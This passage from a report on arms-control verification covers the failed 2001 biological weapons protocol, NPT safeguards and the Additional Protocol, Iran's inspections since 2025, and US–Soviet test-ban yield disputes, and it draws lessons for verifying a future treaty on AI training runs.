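The parties first tried exchanging information. In 1986 they agreed to report every year on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Nobody checked the reports, and for many years fewer than half of the parties submitted one.

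In 1991 the treaty's member states also asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. In four meetings in 1992 and 1993 the experts assessed 21 measures. Some, such as satellite images and searches of scientific publications, could be used from a distance. Others, such as interviews, samples and permanent monitoring, required access to a site. The group concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful, and it left governments to decide whether such combinations would be good enough.

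A special conference in 1994 told a new Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement, which could include verification. The group began work in January 1995 and made decisions by consensus. A working paper by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) shows how far apart the delegations were after two years. Under its draft text, each party would send an initial declaration to a future organisation within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. The negotiators put square brackets around anything in dispute, including the organisation, the number of days and the word "verification".

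In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text of about 200 pages. The table summarises its main measures.

| Measure | What the text required or allowed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports on biodefence programmes, the highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites | Many ordinary laboratories and factories did not have to report |
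| Visits | Staff of a new organisation could visit declared sites chosen at random, and could propose a visit to clear up a doubtful declaration | The host had about two weeks' notice of a random visit and controlled what the visitors saw |
| Investigations | A party could request an investigation of an alleged attack or of a suspicious site, declared or not | Investigating a site required a majority vote of the organisation's executive council |

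### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. Since the group needed consensus, the negotiations stopped. In December the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year to avoid a complete breakdown.

Above all, American officials doubted that the protocol would catch violators. Biological weapons require much the same equipment as legitimate work. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A violator could leave a secret site out of its declaration or clean up a declared one in the two weeks before a visit. The officials feared that inspectors would then report that a cheating country was complying.

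The protocol's supporters wanted to make cheating harder, though they did not expect to expose every violator. Cheating would be harder because a government would have to keep its declarations consistent with what visitors, intelligence agencies and its own scientists knew. The Soviet Union, for example, would have had to explain the very large factories in its weapons programme.

Iraq provides the best evidence on whether inspectors can find such weapons, and it partly supports both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol offered. They visited the country's main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, and Iraqi officials told them it was for making animal feed. Iraq admitted producing biological agents only in 1995, after the inspectors had found records of imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use.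 The inspectors succeeded by combining visits with trade records after visits alone had failed, but this took four years in a defeated country that could not openly refuse them.

The United States also objected that visits could expose commercial secrets. It had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and its companies feared that visitors would learn about their production strains and methods. Supporters replied that the host could cover equipment, refuse access to particular rooms and offer other evidence instead. American negotiators had pressed for some of these limits. In the final text, the limits reduced the risk to companies but also made inspectors less likely to find anything, so the United States could object both that visits were still intrusive and that they were unlikely to detect violations.

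Biodefence raised a similar conflict. A country that declares which diseases it is preparing for may reveal where its defences are weak. If it keeps the work secret, other countries may suspect it is developing weapons. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on several secret American projects, which the government called defensive and had left out of its annual reports. The CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Pentagon staff had built a small production plant in Nevada from parts bought on the open market, and had made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. They wanted to know whether terrorists could do this undetected, and nobody detected the plant. This supported the American argument that small facilities are hard to detect. It also suggested why other governments wanted countries to declare their biodefence programmes.

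The United States also worried about export controls. It belonged to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export restrictions on equipment and materials that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. Iran and some other developing countries wanted the protocol to limit these restrictions among its parties, because Article X of the convention promises them access to peaceful biotechnology. American officials feared that a country could join the protocol, pass a few visits and then demand sensitive equipment. But Tóth's text left export decisions to each government, and most other members of the Australia Group still wanted to finish the protocol.

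The United States was the only country to reject the text outright, though others, including China and Iran, wanted substantial changes. The remaining governments could have concluded a protocol among themselves, as supporters of the cluster-munitions ban later did, but they chose not to. Without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, an inspection system would have left out many of the most important sites.

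### The working group of 2022

For two decades the parties met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. At their 2022 review conference they set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the convention, including "possible legally-binding measures". According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group had fifteen days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and decided by consensus. It was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but missed that date.

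The October 2025 draft contains no verification system but proposes a second group, open to all parties, to develop one. That group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote checks, and rapid investigations of suspected violations. It would also consider whether the convention needs a permanent organisation. The draft would increase the present support unit from four staff to seven.

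CBW Events reported that by February 2026 all delegations accepted the need for a second group but disagreed about what it could discuss. The United States wanted it to focus on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise of peaceful cooperation in Article X. This revived part of the 1990s argument over export controls.

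At the August session, American diplomats also questioned the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). President Donald Trump had seemed keener on verification in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the convention, according to *The Invisible Inspectors* in the newsletter Malone News. Software could search purchase records and genetic data for suspicious patterns, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

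A Dutch diplomat found a compromise that borrowed wording from Article I, and delegates used it to settle most of their differences over what the second group could discuss. By the end of August they had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft. None of this binds them unless they adopt the whole report. They still disagree on issues including controls on transferring biological materials and technology, one of the most contested subjects in August according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions, and either could block it.

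The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events reported that some delegates have already begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

Verification is back on the agenda, but mostly as a subject for further talks. If the parties approve the second group in 2027, it would normally report to the following review conference, which the chairman expects in 2032. That would be 57 years after the ban entered into force, and governments would still have to ratify any resulting protocol.

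### Was the unverified ban worth having?

The convention has 189 parties, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Guthrie writes in CBW Events that the convention played a major part in keeping these weapons rare. This is hard to test, because armies already had doubts about germ weapons before 1972 and the United States gave them up before the treaty existed. But the ban affected how governments dealt with the Soviet programme once they knew of it. Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep a promise it had made, and Yeltsin treated the programme as a violation that had to end. Without the convention, Moscow could have answered that it had only promised not to use such weapons first.

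As critics say, the ban helped the Soviet government pretend it had disarmed while Biopreparat hid the weapons work behind civilian research. But the ban probably did not cause the programme. Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and their government would not have accepted inspectors in 1972. If the other negotiators had insisted on them, the result would probably have been the same programme and no ban.

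Later events also suggest that the ban weakened the pressure for inspections. The parties did not begin negotiating a protocol until twenty years after the convention entered into force. When the United States rejected the text in 2001, it remained a party to the convention and every other party still owed it the same duties, so supporters of inspections had nothing to withhold. If the ban had depended on the protocol, the American government would have had to weigh its objections against losing the ban. In the chemical weapons talks, negotiators did not ban possession until they had agreed on inspections, and they obtained both in 1993, although chemical weapons were also easier to inspect for.

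The parties that complied could also accept the risk that the Soviet Union would cheat. The United States had already decided it did not need biological weapons, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Under an unverified AI treaty, a government that stopped training more capable models would give up something it wanted, and a rival that continued in secret could gain a lead.

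## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: verification by separate agreements

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left the details of inspection to later agreements, but it required states without nuclear weapons to conclude those agreements by set deadlines. Some states were years late, but nearly all the states required to have an agreement now have one. The Biological Weapons Convention never required its parties to agree on inspections, and more than fifty years later they still have none. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is less promising as a model for AI in that it requires no inspections of the five countries that already had nuclear weapons.

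### What the treaty settled and what it left open

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and keeps the right to use nuclear energy peacefully.

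Article III requires the parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that a state is not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The treaty's eleven articles, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, do not specify how often inspectors may visit or which buildings they may enter. Each state settles these points with the IAEA in a safeguards agreement. The original parties had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and a state that joins later must begin by the day it joins. The agreement must be in force within 18 months of the start of talks.

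When the treaty took effect in March 1970, nobody had written a standard inspection agreement. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) let its staff negotiate from partial drafts, and the agency published the complete model in May 1971. For more than a year, states had a binding duty to accept inspections without knowing exactly what the inspections would involve. They could tolerate this partly because the agency had existed since 1957 and already inspected individual reactors. Governments negotiating over AI have no comparable agency, though some have proposed one.

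Article III also bars parties from exporting nuclear material, or specialised equipment for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. A country that wanted a foreign reactor therefore had a practical reason to let inspectors in.

### How well the deadlines held

The first agreements were due by about March 1972. Iran was an original party, but its agreement entered into force only on 15 May 1974 (IAEA 1974). West Germany and Italy avoided the deadline by waiting to ratify. They signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, after agreeing with the IAEA on how its inspectors would work alongside Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate.

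At the end of 2024, 184 of the world's 188 states without nuclear weapons had a safeguards agreement in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The exceptions were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan has not joined the treaty. The other three joined between 1970 and 1985 and are decades past the treaty's deadline for having an agreement in force. None of them has a nuclear industry, and the treaty sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

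The delay mattered much more in North Korea, which joined on 12 December 1985. Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) write that the Soviet Union had urged it to join and would apparently supply two reactors only if it did. Its safeguards agreement should have been in force by June 1987, but the agency had first sent it the wrong model agreement, one for individual sites, and allowed another 18 months. North Korea missed that deadline too. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea said it felt threatened by American nuclear weapons in South Korea. The United States announced in September 1991 that it would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases, and North Korea signed the agreement in January 1992. It entered into force on 10 April, almost five years after the original deadline.

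During those years the agency could inspect only two small research facilities, under an agreement from 1977. North Korea started up a larger reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and around 1987 began building a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The ban on making weapons applied to North Korea throughout, but nobody had the right to inspect these new facilities.

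### The model agreement

In the corrected version of the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the agency checks them, much as in a financial audit.

The state first sets up a national accounting system. It divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", places where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It then gives the agency the design of each plant and an initial report listing all nuclear material under safeguards. This report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. After that, the state reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens.

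From time to time the plant's staff stop and measure what they actually have. They compare the result with the accounts:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 880 kg. The accounts should show 420 kg. If the staff find only 417 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and no measurement is exact, so the gap does not prove theft. But an error of 1% in measuring the deliveries would come to 9 kg, which the agency considers enough for a bomb. A government could try to hide a diversion within errors of this size, so the agency has to give the limits of accuracy along with each result.

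Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, take their own measurements and send samples for analysis. They can also use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They give 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice for most others. They can also make some visits unannounced.

The model also limits inspection time, measured in inspector-days per year. For a large plutonium plant, the limit is 30 × √E, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. The plant in the example has a throughput of about 900 kg, so its limit is about 900 inspector-days, the equivalent of three inspectors working full time. For an ordinary reactor, the limit is 50 inspector-days.

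Several rules protect commercial secrets. A state can reject individual inspectors, have officials accompany them, and ask them to read sensitive plant designs on its own premises. During routine inspections, inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the accounts. The treaty's preamble had already endorsed inspection at such points, partly because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or learn their methods.

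If this access is not enough, the agency can request a special inspection, including at other locations, but it has to consult the state first. The agency's board can demand urgent action, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nothing has been diverted. The board does not have to prove diversion, which makes it harder for a government to benefit from obstructing inspectors.

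### How much material, and how quickly

To define a serious loss, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming that the necessary factories already exist and that the state has tested its methods. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match this conversion time. The last column of the table gives the agency's traditional detection goals.

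| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

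For metal, the agency's time goal for detecting a loss is longer than the conversion time, so a well-prepared government could finish the weapon parts before the agency was due to notice. With low-enriched uranium, other governments would have much more time to respond. An AI inspectorate would need similar figures for how large a training run has to be to matter and how long a developer needs to finish one.

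### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards in 1972. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They soon discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no reason to enter under the model agreement. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun an emergency project to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

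The earlier inspections had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had done little to establish whether they were complete. A secret plant that used undeclared uranium would never appear in the accounts, so even perfect accounting could not expose it. The agency could have requested a special inspection, but it had never used this power to enter an undeclared site and had no firm evidence of where to look.

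Inspectors applied this lesson in North Korea a year later. The government submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992, and the IAEA took samples at the nearly completed plutonium plant that month or soon afterwards. North Korea claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Part of any batch of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when the batch was last purified. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared.

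The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. The United States supplied satellite images of them, but North Korea refused access. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused again and in March announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June.

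Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for promised reactors and fuel oil, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

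The inspectors detected a false declaration within months of gaining access, even though North Korea had had years to prepare. But they could not force North Korea to comply, and it could legally leave the treaty with three months' notice.

### The Additional Protocol

After these two cases, the IAEA wanted to look for nuclear activities that states had not declared. It could make some improvements under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. Amending the treaty was unrealistic because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the agency's board, and then ratification by the same states. In May 1997, the board instead approved a Model Additional Protocol, which each state could add to its own safeguards agreement.

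According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol aims to give the agency a more complete picture of a country's nuclear programme. The table shows the main differences.

| | Model agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, related research without nuclear material, manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components, and trade in specialised equipment |
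| Access | Strategic points during routine inspections | Any building on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and further places for environmental samples |
| Usual notice | 24 hours or one week | 24 hours, or two hours for another building when inspectors are already at the site |

Environmental samples are often swabs wiped across a surface. They can pick up particles that show what kind of uranium or plutonium a building once contained, even after a thorough cleaning. The state can still protect its secrets, but if it cannot give access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions in another way.

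Like the declarations proposed for biological weapons, this wider reporting makes an entire secret programme harder to hide. Inspectors still cannot search a whole country, and they could miss a small site if no intelligence or satellite images point to it.

According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement. Algeria signed an Additional Protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

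Governments give several reasons for staying outside the protocol. Brazil argues that it is voluntary and should not become the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Brazil also has its own enrichment technology and a naval reactor programme to protect. Some states refuse further duties while the nuclear-weapon states, in their view, neglect their promise to disarm. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the treaty. Even Russia and South Africa, which want every state to adopt the protocol, say it must remain voluntary.

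Updating simpler agreements has also been slow. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual procedures. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness and approved a stricter one. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the old text, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether they comply. When verification depends on separate agreements, the agency can improve the standard text quickly, but each state decides whether to accept it.

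### Iran since the attacks of 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods and stopped in February 2021, leaving inspectors with less access as its enrichment programme grew.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement. The board said Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. This account comes from an agency report of 13 November 2026, whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

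Before the attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has verified where the uranium is now. Inspectors visited some undamaged facilities later in 2025 and the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since the June 2025 war. According to the November report, the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, which is different from concluding that it has. The board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

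Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Its diplomats in Vienna added, in a note published by the Iranian outlet Mehr News, that safeguards agreements contain no provisions for wartime. They are right that there are no specific wartime rules, but the model agreement covers "unusual circumstances", in which a state may limit inspectors' access if it promptly makes arrangements that still let the agency do its job. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran.

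JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that on 18 November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking Iran for "gradual, technical steps". The inspectors had given other governments a fairly precise figure for Iran's uranium, and everyone could see when the checks stopped. But Israel and the United States bombed facilities that Iran had declared and opened to inspection. Other governments may now worry that declaring a sensitive site makes it easier to attack, and the same worry could arise over large data centres.

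### The review conference of 2026

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. Their latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to end without one.

The United States and Iran argued throughout the 11th NPT Review Conference about Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it. Negotiators kept weakening the draft to try to reach consensus. They removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to the New START nuclear treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends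 with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that these conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, which also caused the failures in 2015 and 2022.

Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty and the safeguards agreements remain in force. Inspectors do not need a new mandate from each review conference, and the agency's board can act by majority vote. These arrangements have protected routine verification from the deadlock among the parties. An AI treaty could separate its inspectorate from its political conference in the same way.

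### Who accepts inspections

The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. All five have voluntarily offered a list of certain civilian facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can choose some of these to inspect. The states can also withdraw material from safeguards, and the agency plans for the possibility that a state will do so without telling it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only of particular facilities or supplies.

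This arrangement was possible in 1968 because the treaty's main purpose was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The five already had them, so inspecting their power plants would have revealed little that mattered. The United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants mainly to reassure West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

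The United States and China would be the main subjects of an AI treaty, since their companies develop most of the frontier models. If they accepted only voluntary inspections, the inspectorate could monitor nearly every other country and still miss the most dangerous training runs. This arrangement might help prevent dangerous AI from spreading, especially if the leading countries sold advanced chips only to states that accepted inspectors, but it would not give either the United States or China information about what the other's developers were doing.

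The agency's method of enforcement would also be weaker against the United States and China. It can report a violation to the Security Council, but either country can veto any action there. North Korea and Iran have no veto, yet the Council's resolutions and sanctions did not restore full inspections in those countries.

The nuclear-weapon states accepted one general duty about their own arsenals. Article VI requires all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but they agreed on limits and inspections in separate treaties with each other. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

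## US–Soviet nuclear treaties: protocols that delayed or accompanied the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union tried two of the four designs. In the 1970s they signed limits on underground nuclear tests, but did not ratify them until they had agreed on better verification in 1990. Their missile treaties, beginning in 1987, included inspections from the start. Those inspections worked for years between governments with thousands of warheads aimed at each other, but none of the missile treaties is in force today.

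### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear explosion in the air, under water or in space leaves traces that other countries can detect from outside. A contained underground explosion mostly produces seismic waves. In the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to places where suspicious tremors had occurred.

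The two governments bargained for years over the number of inspections. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, when the United States had suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to inspections again in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but would accept only two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly suggested 30 inspections over seven years, a little more than four a year. By then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even his own offer, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

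War on the Rocks points out that no seismologist had calculated either number. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept. American officials argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written in March 1963, replied that seismology had improved so much that the demand for inspections no longer seemed justified.

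According to the IAEA, 34 US senators proposed a partial ban on nuclear tests at the end of May. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one, and it entered into force two months later. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border.

Leaving out the disputed part produced a treaty within months and greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It also let the three governments move their tests underground and keep developing warheads. Governments could probably agree fairly quickly on an AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can already see, such as very large data centres. But developers would then have a reason to train models in places the treaty didn't cover.

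### A limit without a ratified treaty

In the summer of 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted something to sign at a summit in Moscow and could not agree on strategic missiles. They settled for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases.)

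According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the treaty's yield limit had little to do with verification. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the American figure overnight because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits.

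The limit did not apply until the spring of 1976. Until then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the permitted yield and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. An AI treaty with a distant starting date would give developers a similar reason to rush their largest training runs.

Negotiators used those two years to close a loophole. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals and create underground gas storage, and such explosions could also serve as warhead tests. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976, applied the 150-kiloton limit to each of these explosions. It allowed several devices to be fired together, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, if the other side could measure each one.

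For weapons tests, each government would rely on its own seismic stations. To make the readings more accurate, the two sides promised to exchange the yields of some past tests and geological data about their test sites. This exchange was due only after ratification, but senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted the estimates of Soviet yields, which the data would have improved. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

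Jimmy Carter withdrew both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban and feared that opponents of a complete ban would attach conditions to a partial one. Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing and insisted on better verification before ratifying the two treaties. Both governments had already announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Over the next 14 years, while the limit remained unratified, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

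### One signal, two yields

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion in two steps. They measure its magnitude from the size of the first seismic waves to arrive, on a scale where one whole unit means waves ten times as large. Then they convert magnitude into yield with a formula based on earlier explosions of known size. The formula depends on where the explosion took place. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one for each country's main test site, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

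Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk (Kazakhstan): magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Suppose stations around the world record a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.0. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a log₁₀ Y of (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about 2.07, which is a yield of 117 kilotons. The Nevada formula gives (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.57, which is 370 kilotons.

| Measured magnitude | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula | Yield by the Nevada formula |
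|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 117 kilotons | 370 kilotons |
| 6.1 | 158 kilotons | 491 kilotons |

An analyst using the Nevada formula would therefore accuse the Soviet Union of testing at more than twice the limit when the test was legal. Another Nevada formula, published in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 300 kilotons for the same signal, still double the limit.

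The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. Kazakhstan's rock transmits it better, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. American scientists had known of this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

In the table, an increase of 0.1 in magnitude raises the estimated yield by about a third, enough to make a legal test look like a breach. Since weapon designers could not predict yields exactly either, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

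When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the formula needed a correction for geology. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which presents the accusers' side, says that Carter's officials had explained away tests that looked like 300 kilotons, and that within a year the Soviet Union was again testing at what appeared to be about twice the limit. The half-sized correction may explain much of this apparent excess. By the formulas above, it would make a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons look like one of about 265.

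Even with the right formula, individual measurements vary. In the 1970s American officials considered their estimates accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A government that wants to cheat cannot choose whether the error will make its test look smaller or larger. Seismologists could also have reduced the variation by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Three independent measurements, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

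Reagan's officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. By 1990 the United States had better data, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. The committee thought the Soviet Union had either complied or slightly exceeded the limit a few times.

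Van der Vink and Paine, who supported a complete test ban, argue that the verification dispute was largely a pretext. The agencies that judged whether the United States could verify test limits also wanted to keep testing. Officials' statements at the time lend this some support, but the Senate committee still considered the uncertainty about Soviet yields reason enough to negotiate stricter protocols. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains why such arguments are hard to settle. Whether a treaty is verifiable depends on how much risk is acceptable, and people who disagree about the treaty's value will disagree about that too.

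Compute thresholds could cause the same kind of dispute. To estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use, an inspector needs a conversion formula suited to the chips and software inside. If governments exchange this information only after ratification, they may spend years accusing each other of violations based on the wrong formula.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

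Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A stronger explosion crushes it faster. The method requires knowing the exact distance between the cable and the bomb. At around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

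The method also requires the host's cooperation weeks in advance, so it cannot be used on a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because CORRTEX took time away from work on verifying a complete ban.

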